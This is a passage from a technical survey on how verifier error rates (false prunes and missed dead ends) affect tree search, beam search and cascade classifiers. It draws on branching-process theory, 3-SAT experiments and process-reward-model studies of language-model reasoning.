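In a long search, only the part of the ROC curve where α is very small matters, and the area under the curve is a poor measure of that part. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much results depend on which part of the curve is used. It studies rejection sampling, in which a model draws complete answers until one scores above the cutoff. If a share p of answers are correct, the average number of draws is 1/[p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β].

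A lenient cutoff accepts an answer after few draws, so results on a small budget depend on the end of the curve where nearly everything passes. A strict cutoff needs many draws, so results on a large budget depend on the other end, where almost nothing passes. Dorner and colleagues proved that small-budget results can usually be consistent both with no further improvement and with eventual perfect accuracy, because the curve's shape at one end does not determine its shape at the other. In their tests on school mathematics problems, a small and a large verifier gave the same accuracy with few samples, but their accuracies diverged as the number of samples grew.

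Their theorems concern complete answers, but the curve has the same two ends for partial solutions. A search that permanently prunes branches over many checks needs a very small α, so it operates at the lenient end. Drawing hundreds of answers and keeping the best tests a verifier at the strict end, so good results there do not show that the verifier is safe for permanent pruning.

The curve also changes with the data. Iyengar measured an area under the curve of 0.79 for an agent's patches to software problems when he pooled all the problems, but 0.75 within individual problems. The pooled figure was higher partly because the verifier gave higher scores to easier problems. That does not help a search, which has to compare states within one problem.

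A cutoff may also need resetting when the model that writes the solutions changes. For 16 of 19 reward models in Iyengar's data, wrong answers from a larger language model passed a fixed cutoff more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared once he set a separate cutoff for each language model so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed.

### Cutoffs for a whole sequence of checks

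*Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector in which errors compound in the same way. The detector moves a small window across an image and passes each window through a series of classifiers, called a *cascade*. If any classifier rejects a window, the detector discards it for good. The share of faces that get through the cascade is therefore the product of the shares that pass each stage, with each share measured only on the faces that reach that stage. To detect 90 per cent of faces with ten stages, each stage has to let through about 99 per cent of the faces that reach it. The share it can wrongly reject is the critical rate of 1.05 per cent in the first table above.

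The rates of wrong acceptance also multiply across a cascade's stages, so fewer errors get through. If each stage accepts 30 per cent of the windows without faces, only about six in a million pass all ten stages. A search tree lacks this advantage because a dead state that passes a check produces more dead states. With five children per state and a miss rate of 30 per cent, the expected number of surviving dead states grows by half at each level.

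Viola and Jones could therefore use very lenient stages. After training each stage, they lowered its cutoff until the stages trained so far together detected the required share of faces in a validation set. If too many windows without faces still passed, they added more image features to the stage. The first stage used only two features and, on the validation set, detected every face while rejecting 60 per cent of the windows without faces. Early stages rejected most windows, so the detector averaged 270 processor instructions per window, although the full 32-stage cascade took more than 80,000 operations.

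Later stages had a harder task, because the windows that reached them had already passed the earlier ones. At the same detection rate, these stages let through a larger share of windows without faces. A tree search probably has a similar problem, since many of the dead states it reaches at depth descend from dead states the verifier has already accepted. A miss rate measured on randomly chosen states may therefore be too low.

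A classifier can be made to favour one error over the other during training, as well as by moving the cutoff afterwards. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones trained a face detector so that missing a face counted for more than a false alarm. Applying the extra weight only at the start had little effect, because the first feature selected absorbed all of it. Spreading the weight over every round of training worked better. At a detection rate of 91 per cent, the new cascade made about half as many false alarms as one trained in the ordinary way.

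Designers can also set a cutoff directly on whole paths. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) do this in *E-valuator* for language-model agents, using a verifier's score for each action. After each action, their method combines the scores so far into a measure of how likely the run is to fail, and flags the run if this measure exceeds the cutoff. To choose the cutoff, they record the highest value that each run in a set of successful runs reached at any step. They then set the cutoff so that, allowing for sampling error, only a chosen share of successful runs would ever exceed it.

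Testing whole paths controls path survival without assuming that errors are independent or occur at a constant rate. By the formula of Sadhuka and colleagues, guaranteeing 90 per cent survival with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 29 successful runs. If each run has 100 checks, that comes to 2,900 verdicts, almost the same as the 2,844 needed earlier when testing separate states.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three agents, and report that it controlled false alarms and detected failing runs better than simpler ways of using the scores. When they stopped the flagged runs on one dataset, the agent kept up to 90 per cent of its original accuracy while using 80 per cent of the tokens.

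The guarantee applies only to new runs that resemble the calibration runs, so it does not cover a search that explores states the agent would rarely reach by itself. It also covers only runs that end in success, so it does not protect states from which the agent fails, even though they may still be viable. The guarantee also sets no minimum on how many failing runs the method catches, so a weak verifier can satisfy it by flagging almost nothing.

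## Tests on constraint problems, and why several solutions relax the limit

Most constraint puzzles have several solutions, and a search needs only one, so it may tolerate more false prunes than the limit for a single path allows. Phua and colleagues measured how many more by adding mistakes at known rates to a verifier that otherwise makes none.

### Adding errors to a perfect verifier

The puzzles were 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and 200 clauses. Phua and colleagues built each formula around a known solution, so every puzzle had at least one. At each state, an exact solver checked whether any solution remained below it, and the search pruned the state if none did. In one series of runs, the experimenters flipped a share of the "viable" verdicts to "dead", which creates false prunes. In another, they flipped "dead" verdicts to "viable", which creates missed dead ends. The table gives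 the results for false prunes. Its last column is the single-path prediction (1 − α)²⁰, since a solution path had about 20 branch points.

| False-prune rate (α) | Prune precision | Puzzles solved | Predicted survival of one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2% | 84.6% | 100% | 79% |
| 2.2% | 77.3% | 99% | 64% |
| 5.0% | 64.8% | 96% | 36% |
| 10.1% | 58.3% | 88.6% | 12% |
| 14.9% | 56.3% | 70.5% | 4% |
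| 19.6% | 52.9% | 55.9% | 1.3% |
| 30.3% | 48.0% | 17.4% | 0.07% |
| 40.9% | 39.1% | 3.5% | 0.003% |
| 51.8% | 32.5% | 0% | below 0.001% |

False prunes eventually ruin the search, but much later than the single-path formula predicts. At a false-prune rate of 10 per cent, the solver still solved nearly nine in ten puzzles, although a given path had only a 12 per cent chance of surviving. About two in five of the states it discarded at that rate were viable.

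The precision column also shows that the mix of states changes as errors increase. If the verifier misses no dead ends, the share of viable states can be calculated from α and the precision. It is 94 per cent at the lowest nonzero error rate and about 80 per cent at the three highest. This is probably because, after a false prune, the solver has to try an alternative, which is more often dead. The verifier's errors therefore alter the viable share, which is another reason to state requirements in terms of α.

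Missed dead ends had no effect at any rate tested, and the solver found a solution to every puzzle even when the experimenters flipped half of the "dead" verdicts. The binary-tree calculation for independent misses makes this plausible. At β = 0.5, a missed dead state leads on average to two extra visits for each level below it, or 40 visits if 20 levels remain. That is a small number for a solver that can make hundreds of backtracks.

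With no look-ahead, the solver missed every dead end until a contradiction appeared, and it solved only 50.8 per cent of the puzzles within its budget. The perfect detector cut the number of backtracks per solved puzzle from 518 to 1.9. The experiment has no results for miss rates between 50 and 100 per cent, so it does not show where the losses begin.

Interpolating between the rows for 19.6 and 30.3 per cent gives a break-even point at an α of about 21 per cent. At that rate, a detector that catches every dead end solves as many puzzles as a solver with no look-ahead, and above it, switching the detector off would be better. But the break-even point depends on how well the solver chooses its branches. Phua and colleagues also ran a solver that chose variables by standard hand-written rules and turned back only at exposed contradictions. It solved every puzzle of this size, so look-ahead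 could not have raised the number solved, and false prunes could have lowered it.

The pattern in the table does not seem to be limited to these puzzles. Phua and colleagues found the same steady decline with rising α in 3-SAT with 100 variables and in graph colouring with 30 nodes. They also report that the threshold held when they concentrated errors at certain depths, clustered them, or tied them to the verifier's confidence, and when they used random formulas not built around a known solution. In the main table, only the rows at about 10, 20 and 30 per cent average several runs, but the variation between those runs was at most three percentage points, far smaller than the drop.

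### The multi-path formula

Such a puzzle would have about 2,800 solutions on average if its clauses were chosen at random. Each clause with three variables rules out one in eight of their settings, so a random setting satisfies all 200 clauses with probability (7/8)²⁰⁰, and there are 2⁵⁰ possible settings. The average for the test puzzles should be higher, because building a formula around a known solution favours formulas with many solutions. However, the number of solutions varies widely between puzzles, so a typical one may have far fewer than the average.

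Phua and colleagues model this redundancy with R solution paths of M checks each. If the paths fail independently, the chance that all R fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. Therefore

chance of keeping at least one path = 1 − (1 − (1 − α)ᴹ)ᴿ.

This curve, fitted to the 50-variable results, accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation. The paper does not state the fitted values of M and R, but possible values can be checked against the table. With M fixed at 20, no single R fits every row, because matching the results takes about 7 paths at α = 5 per cent, 17 at 10.1 per cent, 64 at 19.6 per cent and about 1,300 at 40.9 per cent. With M = 8 and R = 4, the formula comes within about three percentage points of every row.

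The formula fits the curve closely, but Phua and colleagues call M and R "effective" numbers, and these puzzles need not actually have four solutions, each eight checks deep. A path of 20 checks may behave like one of eight because many of its states have a viable alternative close by, so a false prune there matters less. The fitted numbers therefore can't be applied to a puzzle of another size or kind.

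Phua and colleagues also describe the multi-path model as a strict lower bound on the solve rate. But the formula is an upper bound if R counts the actual solution paths, each with M checks, and errors are independent from state to state.

The reason is that solution paths share their early states. Suppose α is 10 per cent and two paths of 20 checks have the first 19 in common. The formula treats the paths as independent and gives a 22.8 per cent chance that at least one survives. But they pass the 19 shared checks with probability 0.9¹⁹, and at least one then passes its last check with probability 0.99. The actual chance is therefore 13.4 per cent, only slightly above the 12.2 per cent for one path.

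A lemma by Ted Harris extends this to any number of paths. *A short proof of the Harris-Kesten Theorem* states it for a set whose elements are each switched on or off independently. An event is increasing if switching on more elements can never undo it, and decreasing if switching more off can never undo it. Harris proved that two events of the same kind are never negatively correlated. Here the elements are the viable states, and a state is on if the verifier keeps it. A path's failure is a decreasing event, so one path failing never makes another less likely to fail. The chance that all R paths fail is therefore at least the product in the formula, and the chance that at least one survives is at most the formula's value.

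The bound can also hold when errors are dependent. As *T. E. Harris' contributions to interacting particle systems and percolation* (2011) recounts, Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre later proved the same kind of positive association for a class of dependent variables. For verifier errors in that class, the formula is still an upper bound if each path's true chance of survival replaces (1 − α)ᴹ.

The claim of a lower bound holds if R counts only paths that share no checks, because further solutions can only raise the chance of success. But a binary tree has at most two such paths, one through each child of the root. With M = 20 and α = 10.1 per cent, two separate paths give a 22 per cent chance of success, far below the 88.6 per cent that the solver achieved. To explain the results, a model has to include the branching between the root and the solutions.

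### A limit that does not depend on depth

Suppose every viable state has k viable children and the verifier keeps each one independently with probability 1 − α. A viable state then has k(1 − α) surviving viable children on average. The surviving part of the tree tends to grow from level to level if this number is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1.

This is a *branching process*, a model that Galton and Watson devised around 1873 to explain why family names disappear. A name survives if enough sons pass it on, just as a search survives if each viable state passes on enough viable children. Devroye, in *Branching Processes and Their Applications in the Analysis of Tree Structures*, proves that a family has a positive chance of lasting forever if the average number of children is above 1, and is certain to die out if the average is 1 or less. The one exception is a family in which everyone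 has exactly one child. Applied to the search, the condition is

k(1 − α) > 1, or α < 1 − 1/k.

This limit does not depend on depth. With two viable children per state, α can be anything below 50 per cent, whether the tree has 20 levels or 2,000, but the limit for a single path shrinks roughly as 1/M.

The chance of survival follows from the same reasoning. Let x be the chance that a viable state has an unbroken line of surviving descendants to any depth. For k = 2, a given child fails to start such a line if the verifier prunes it or if its own descendants die out, which has probability 1 − (1 − α)x. Both children must fail for the parent to fail, so

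1 − x = (1 − (1 − α)x)².

One solution is x = 0. The other, which applies when α is below one half, is

x = 1 − (α/(1 − α))².

At α = 20 per cent this equals 1 − (1/4)², or about 94 per cent, whereas a single path with 20 checks would survive about 1 per cent of the time.

Puzzles in which every viable state has two viable children are too easy to be of much interest, since any choice leads to a solution. A k below 2 can represent a mixture of states. In the table, k = 1.1 means that one viable state in ten has two viable children and the others have one, and k = 1.5 means that half have two.

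| α | One path, 20 checks | One path, 100 checks | k = 1.1, any depth | k = 1.5, any depth | k = 2, any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 81% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 50% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 0 | 86% | 99% |
| 20% | 1% | below 0.001% | 0 | 62.5% | 94% |
| 30% | 0.08% | below 0.001% | 0 | 20% | 82% |
| 40% | 0.004% | below 0.001% | 0 | 0 | 56% |

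A zero means that survival becomes ever less likely with depth, though a shallow search may still succeed. For k = 2 at exactly α = 50 per cent, the chance is 15 per cent after 20 levels and 4 per cent after 100. The column for k = 1.1 shows that even a little redundancy helps. If only one viable state in ten offers a second way forward, a verifier that wrongly prunes 5 per cent of viable states still leaves an even chance that a path survives however deep the search goes.

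The 3-SAT results fit this model surprisingly well. If 2,800 solutions lie 20 branchings below the root, k is the twentieth root of 2,800, or about 1.5, so the limit on α is about 33 per cent. The next table compares the solve rates with the predictions of a 20-level branching process at k = 1.5 and of the multi-path formula at M = 8 and R = 4.

| α | Puzzles solved | Multi-path formula (values fitted) | Branching process (k from solution count) |
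|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 96% | 99% | 94% |
| 10.1% | 89% | 89% | 86% |
| 14.9% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 19.6% | 56% | 54% | 64% |
| 30.3% | 17% | 20% | 27% |
| 40.9% | 3.5% | 6% | 3% |

The branching process is less accurate than the fitted formula, but its predictions are within about ten percentage points of the solve rate in every row, even though it doesn't use those rates as input. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the number of solutions varies widely between puzzles and solutions tend to resemble one another. Still, it shows that a plausible amount of redundancy is enough to explain the gap.

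Phua and colleagues say that the threshold tightens at 100 variables in line with the 1/M rule. Yet the average number of solutions to a random formula with four clauses per variable grows exponentially with the number of variables, so k need not fall as puzzles grow. In the model, the tolerable error rate should level off above zero if each level keeps the same redundancy, but it could keep shrinking if the second choices become concentrated in a few parts of the tree. Solve rates at several more sizes are needed to tell which happens.

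Real trees are uneven, with many viable choices at some levels and few at others. *Survival of inhomogeneous Galton-Watson processes* (Broman and Meester, 2008) determined the *branching number*, a kind of effective average, for random trees whose average number of children changes from one generation to the next. Its reciprocal is the smallest share of connections that can remain while an endless path is still possible, so in a search 1 − α must exceed it. If levels with two viable children per state alternate with levels that have one, every two levels multiply the number of surviving states by 2(1 − α)². The effective k is then √2, about 1.41, and the limit on α is 29 per cent.

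Heavy pruning need not make a search slow either. Stone and Sipala (1986), in *The Average Complexity of Depth-First Search with Backtracking and Cutoff*, analysed a binary tree in which the program cuts off states at random and loses everything below them. The average number of states it visits grows only linearly with depth, whatever the cutoff probability. The search usually fails early when cutoffs are frequent, and usually succeeds without much backtracking when they are rare. They suggest this helps explain why some instances of problems that are intractable in the worst case are easy in practice. In the example with k = 2 and α = 20 per cent, only 5 per cent of viable children survive the verifier and then lose all their descendants, and the search makes fewer than two visits on average for each of these.

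### When a problem has only one way forward

The branching limit helps only if alternatives keep appearing along the path. If each viable state has exactly one viable child, k is 1 and the limit on α falls to zero as the path gets longer.

A well-formed Sudoku has a single solution, so each empty cell has only one viable value at every point of a correct search. A solver can lower M instead. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) describes an ordinary GPT-2 model that combines imitation of simple Sudoku rules with guessing and backtracking, and solves 99 per cent of puzzles. Its training aims to minimise the number of guesses, and the solver guesses only one level deep. A correct path therefore includes very few uncertain decisions, although the puzzle has dozens of empty cells.

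A puzzle with a single correct answer can still have several paths to it, though the choices may narrow after the first step. In the Game of 24, the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 allow at least four viable first steps: 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 13 − 10 and 9 + 10. Wrongly pruning one of them leaves the other three. But after 13 − 9 = 4, the remaining numbers are 4, 4 and 10, and the only viable next step is 10 − 4 = 6.

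Similarly, a mathematical proof may allow its easy steps in many orders and still depend on one difficult lemma. If every solution needs the same ten steps in a row, the chance that any one attempt gets through them is at most (1 − α)¹⁰, however many alternatives came before. Having several attempts reach those steps helps only if the verifier does not make the same mistake on all of them.

That condition matters because the branching model assumes independent errors. With k = 2 and α = 20 per cent again, survival to any depth falls from 94 to 75 per cent if the verifier always gives the two viable children of a state the same verdict. If it gives the same verdict to all viable states at a given depth, survival over M checks is (1 − α)ᴹ, exactly as for one path, even if the tree contains millions of solutions. This could happen when every solution uses a method the verifier does not recognise.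 Paraphrases of one argument may be nearly as bad, since a verifier that rejects one wording may well reject the others.

For a language model, k also depends on what the model proposes, because the search can't use a viable next step that the model never writes down. If the program samples five distinct next steps and each has a 0.3 probability of being viable, k is 1.5. On a harder problem where the probability is 0.2, k is 1. Because the number of viable proposals varies from state to state, the search then tends to run out of viable branches as depth increases, even if the verifier is perfect. So with a weak generator, a problem that has many solutions can behave as if it had only one, or none.

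Even with a single solution, the limit need not shrink with depth if the search can recover from bad advice. *Searching Trees with Permanently Noisy Advice* (2016) considers a program that looks for one target in a tree. Each node carries a pointer towards the target, and with probability q the pointer is permanently unreliable. Efficient search is possible when q is below a constant times 1/√Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any node has. Above a threshold of that order, the search takes exponential time. The threshold does not depend on depth. Unlike a search with hard pruning, the program can ignore a pointer and revisit the branches it points away from.

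### Verifiers that learn to recognise contradictions

The corruption experiment used artificial errors. Phua and colleagues also trained transformers to choose branches and to backtrack once a contradiction had appeared, which is reactive verification. They compared an ordinary transformer with one restricted to the current state. They ran each with the full record of earlier decisions in the input, as in training, and again with that record removed at every step. The error rates come from their separate test set of 1,314 3-SAT states, with the cutoff at a backtracking probability of 0.5.

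| Model | Earlier decisions in the input | False prunes | Missed contradictions | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to current state | Removed | 9.2% | 53.6% | 93.4% |
| Restricted to current state | Kept | 9.2% | 53.6% | 28.9% |
| Ordinary | Kept | 2.9% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary | Removed | 2.7% | 98.6% | 4.8% |

The model with the best solve rate also has the highest false-prune rate. Without the earlier decisions, the ordinary transformer wrongly pruned less than a third as often as the restricted one, but it solved almost nothing. It made few false prunes largely because it hardly ever backtracked, and it missed nearly 99 per cent of the contradictions. A program that always outputs "continue" has an α of zero but is useless as a verifier, so a low α is weak evidence of a good verifier unless the miss rate is also reported.

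Poor branching choices also held the ordinary model back. When Phua and colleagues added a perfect dead-end detector to the runs that kept the earlier decisions, the share of problems the restricted model solved rose from 28.9 to 100 per cent. The ordinary model's share rose from 16.5 to only 46.3 per cent, and its results varied greatly between training runs. Phua and colleagues could not have found this from α and β, which do not measure how a model chooses its branches.

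In the first two rows of the table, the same model has the same measured error rates but very different solve rates. Phua and colleagues attribute the gap to the current state's position in the input. As the record of decisions grows, the current state moves to later positions than any used in training, even though the model cannot read the earlier entries. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2025) reports a related weakness in transformers trained on step-by-step records of 3-SAT reasoning. They did well on unfamiliar problems of the sizes used in training but had limited success with other lengths. A test on separate states can easily miss this kind of failure if few of those states come from late in a long search.

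The test behind the 9.2 per cent figure labelled a state as viable whenever it contained no exposed contradiction, so some of the "viable" states were really dead. If the model discarded these hidden dead ends more often than truly viable states, its real false-prune rate was below 9.2 per cent. The rate may also have been different during the search, when the model produced its next action without applying the 0.5 cutoff.

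For a single path of 20 checks, a rate of 9.2 per cent is well above the 3.4 per cent limit for keeping half of all paths, although Phua and colleagues describe it as comfortably below their threshold. It would leave only about 15 per cent of the paths. The model probably succeeds anyway because the puzzles have many solutions. In the corruption experiment, a rate of 10.1 per cent still left 88.6 per cent of the puzzles solved, close to the 93.4 per cent here. On puzzles with one solution, the same verifier might do much worse.

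In another test, on 30-variable puzzles, an outside program chose which variable to set, and the transformer decided only whether to continue or backtrack. It judged every exposed contradiction correctly and made no false prunes, but solved only 16.5 per cent of the puzzles. In graph colouring, it solved 38.5 per cent, with 99.5 per cent accuracy and no false prunes. According to Phua and colleagues, the unsolved puzzles required it to detect dead ends before a contradiction appeared.

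### Predicting dead ends before they show

A symbolic program can do some of this proactive work without risking false prunes. Modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), in which each contradiction yields a new clause that rules out the combination of choices that caused it. Phua and colleagues ran such a solver at each branch point but stopped it after a set number of contradictions. If the solver proved within that limit that no solution remained, the search pruned the state. If it reached the limit first, it had proved nothing, so keeping the state was the safe choice. Used this way, the check has an α of exactly zero, and its only errors are missed dead ends.

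| Source of the dead-end verdict | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Exposed contradictions only | 31.1% |
| Solver stopped after 10 contradictions | 45.9% |
| Solver stopped after 50 contradictions | 79.1% |
| Solver stopped after 100 contradictions | 80.1% |
| Perfect detector | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from a small search, which suggests that most of the dead ends the check can detect are shallow. Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 contradictions added only one percentage point, and the remaining runs timed out.

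These losses seem surprising because missing half of all dead ends caused none in the corruption experiment. A likely explanation is that the artificial misses were independent, whereas a dead end that the symbolic check takes too long to refute tends to have descendants that are also hard to refute. The two experiments may also have used different branching choices, since the solver without look-ahead solved 50.8 per cent of puzzles in one and about 31 per cent in the other.

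Phua and colleagues compare these figures with the 93.4 per cent that the restricted transformer achieved alone, and conclude that its learned backtracking closes more of the gap to perfect detection than the bounded solver does. The comparison is uneven because the 93.4 per cent comes from runs that removed the earlier decisions at every step, whereas their breakdown of the computation lists the symbolic combination as working on the full, growing record. With the full record, the transformer alone solved 28.9 per cent, and adding the symbolic check raised this to about 80 per cent. The check also added little computing time, as its two solver calls took about 0.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 5 milliseconds for the neural network.

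Attempts to learn proactive verification failed. Phua and colleagues trained two classifiers, a small feed-forward network and a small transformer, on search states with exact labels for whether a solution remained. At the default cutoff, neither classifier ever triggered pruning. At other cutoffs, they either still never triggered it or did so often enough to remove viable branches and lower the solve rate. The classifiers showed any sign of having learned something with only two of the five restricted transformers.

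They give three reasons. The first is an imbalance between viable and dead states in the training data, which the usual method of giving the rarer class more weight did not correct. The second is a mismatch between training and use. Most dead ends in the records of past searches were shallow and easy, while the solver met hard ones close to the decisions that mattered. The third is that the input features may not show why a state is dead.

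Increasing the training set more than tenfold with data of the same kind did not overcome the mismatch, and a feed-forward verifier still fell short of the precision it needed. Phua and colleagues then addressed the mismatch by retraining the verifier on difficult states from the solver's own searches, but it drifted from one round to the next, and within a few rounds the solve rate had fallen nearly to zero. They still consider training on the solver's own states a plausible approach, although a method that retrains in rounds would first have to prevent that drift.

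## Beam search, where candidates are pruned by rank

In beam search, whether a state is kept depends on its competitors' scores as well as its own. When a language model writes the solution, as in the baseline in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), each state is a *prefix*, the text of the solution up to its latest complete step. The model writes several candidate next steps for each prefix in the beam.

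Suppose the beam has room for two prefixes and a viable one scores 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would keep it. Beam search keeps it if the dead candidates score 0.7 and 0.6, but drops it if they score 0.9 and 0.85. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Frontier* that this loss is permanent.

However, many false prunes in a beam search do no harm. If all 16 candidates are viable and the beam keeps four, it discards 12 viable prefixes, a false-prune rate of 75 per cent, but can still reach a solution from any of the four it kept. The chance that the beam keeps no viable prefix matters more than the false-prune rate.

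### When a dead prefix gets the top score

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) derives a lower bound on this chance for greedy search, which keeps only the top-scored prefix. In the paper's model, each score is the prefix's true value plus a bias and a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The bias has a fixed limit at each depth, and neither this limit nor σ increases as the solution gets longer.

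Their proof uses a cutoff. If every viable candidate scores below it and at least one dead candidate scores above it, greedy search must choose a dead prefix. Let V and D be the numbers of viable and dead candidates, and let Γ be the largest gap between a viable and a dead candidate before random error. With the cutoff λ above the best viable candidate's error-free score,

chance of failure ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^D],

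where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The factor before the brackets is the chance that no viable candidate gets a large upward error, and it shrinks as V grows. The factor in brackets is the chance that some dead candidate gets an error large enough to overcome its deficit, and it grows with D.

With one viable candidate, a gap of 2σ and λ = 0, the viable candidate scores below the cutoff half the time. Each dead candidate has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring above the cutoff, so the chance that at least one does is 15 per cent with seven dead candidates and 77 per cent with 63. Multiplying these chances by one half gives the bounds in the table.

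| Dead candidates | Failure per step, bound | Failure per step, exact | Survival over ten steps, bound | Survival over ten steps, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | at least 7.4% | 29% | at most 46% | 3% |
| 63 | at least 38% | 62% | at most 0.8% | 0.007% |

The exact figures assume that every dead candidate is 2σ behind. They are much higher than the bounds because a dead prefix can also win when both scores are above the cutoff or both are below it. A better choice of λ raises the first bound to only about 12 per cent.

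Joo and Klabjan obtain the ten-step bounds by multiplying the chances of survival at each step, as for a single path under hard pruning. The verifier in this example is not especially bad, since its scores would have an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, the same as for the hypothetical verifier used earlier to compare cutoffs.

An upper bound on the chance of a wrong rejection indicates how much better the scores would have to be. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) study a search that rejects candidates after the first few dozen tokens of a step. They show that if the best of N candidates leads all others by an average of Δ, the chance of rejecting it is at most (N − 1) × e^(−Δ²/4σ²).

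For 90 per cent of greedy searches to survive ten steps, each step can fail at most about 1.05 per cent of the time. By this formula, a lead of 5.1σ is enough against seven competitors and 5.9σ against 63. A direct calculation for normally distributed errors lowers these figures to about 4.2σ and 5.1σ. The required lead grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it is more than twice the 2σ in the example. Cheshmi and colleagues define the best candidate as the one the PRM would score highest at the end of the step, so their guarantee does not cover cases where the PRM scores a wrong step highest.

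### Why more candidates can help or hurt

The comparison between seven and 63 dead candidates assumes a single viable candidate in both cases. This is realistic if a program lists distinct moves and only one works, as in the Game of 24 when 4, 4 and 10 remain. But a language model that samples more next steps will usually find more viable ones too.

Joo and Klabjan include this effect by giving each of N independently sampled candidates the same chance p of being viable. Greedy search can then fail in two ways. With probability (1 − p)^N, no candidate is viable and no verifier can help. Otherwise, the verifier may choose a dead candidate over a viable one. The next table gives exact values for both kinds of failure, again with a gap of 2σ.

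| Chance that a candidate is viable (p) | Candidates | No viable step offered | Viable step passed over | Viable step chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 8 | 34% | 14% | 52% |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.02% | 9% | 91% |
| 1/64 | 8 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| 1/64 | 64 | 36% | 32% | 31% |

With the weaker generator, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 makes the verifier pass over a viable step ten times as often. The search still succeeds more often with 64, because most of these failures occur where 8 candidates would have included no viable step.

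In this model, extra candidates always help. When scoring errors follow the same bell curve, a higher score always means a higher chance that the prefix is viable, and sampling more candidates raises the top score. Joo and Klabjan warn that a larger N may not fix the problem, and many failures can indeed remain, but their assumptions of independent sampling and equal errors give no reason to expect a larger N to make greedy search worse.

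Extra candidates do harm if the number of viable ones stays fixed, or if the highest scores are less trustworthy than moderately high ones. Suppose the scores of dead prefixes have 1.5 times the standard deviation of viable prefixes' scores (σ), with the averages still 2σ apart. Beyond 1.6σ above the viable average, a higher score then makes a prefix less likely to be viable. In a large enough sample, the highest-scoring prefix will nearly always be dead.

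In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a maximum useful number of candidates, 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the quality gap between correct and incorrect candidates. For a gap of 2σ, the maximum is about eight. Their model assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the search draws, and they predict that a search with more candidates than the maximum will do worse than following a single sample.

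That prediction does not follow from their model. With 64 candidates, one of them correct, the top-scored candidate is correct 38 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random draw. A verifier whose scores were pure noise would reduce the search to random choice, so guided search can do worse than unguided sampling only if the scores favour wrong steps.

Dalal and colleagues report results that fit this reading. They tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions, with beam widths from 1 to 4. At width k the search chose among k² candidates, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a wider beam from that of more candidates.

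| Model | PRM scores, width 1 | PRM scores, width 4 | Own confidence, width 1 | Own confidence, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 38.5% |

All three models improved when the search ranked prefixes with a PRM, but two got worse when it ranked them by how confidently the model had written each one. The standard errors for those two were around three percentage points at width 4, so the size of the decline is uncertain. In 25 cases where the wider search turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong path consistently had the higher confidence score. A bias towards fluent but wrong reasoning would produce this pattern.

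Choosing among more candidates does not always improve accuracy with a PRM either. Cinquin and colleagues found that greedy search averaged 71.6 per cent accuracy with six candidates per step and 71.2 per cent with 20. Gan and colleagues kept the beam width at four and varied the number of continuations per prefix from four to 12. Their results varied more with this number when they used a weaker PRM than when they used their own.

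### What a wider beam protects against

A beam that keeps the best w prefixes loses its last viable prefix only if at least w dead prefixes outscore it. Joo and Klabjan extend their bound by replacing the chance that one dead candidate exceeds the cutoff with the chance that w of them do. Setting w = 2 lowers the bound from 7.4 per cent to 0.5 per cent in the example with seven dead candidates.

The exact chance of losing the one viable candidate falls from 29 per cent when the search keeps one prefix to 13 per cent when it keeps two and 3.5 per cent when it keeps four. With 63 dead candidates, the search loses the viable one 34 per cent of the time when it keeps four prefixes and about 10 per cent of the time when it keeps 16. The beam width therefore has to grow with the number of candidates to keep the risk similar.

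In *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) measured such losses in diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in words throughout it over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. They recorded sets of unfinished solutions to school mathematics problems and calculated how often pruning by PRM score would have removed every one in a set that went on to reach a correct answer.

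| Prefixes kept | Early in the process | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 37% | 20% |
| 2 | not tested | 23% | 13% |
| 4 | not tested | 10% | 6% |

Keeping four candidates instead of one reduced the losses by a factor of more than three. The figures may overstate the loss of viable states, because an unfinished solution that ended in a wrong answer might have reached the right one on another attempt. Pruning less often also helped in a live search, where accuracy was 66.5 per cent with two cuts during the process, one every 64 rounds, and 59.4 per cent with eight, one every 16. Frequent pruning adds checks and puts more of them early, when the scores are least reliable.

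### Shared errors and changing noise

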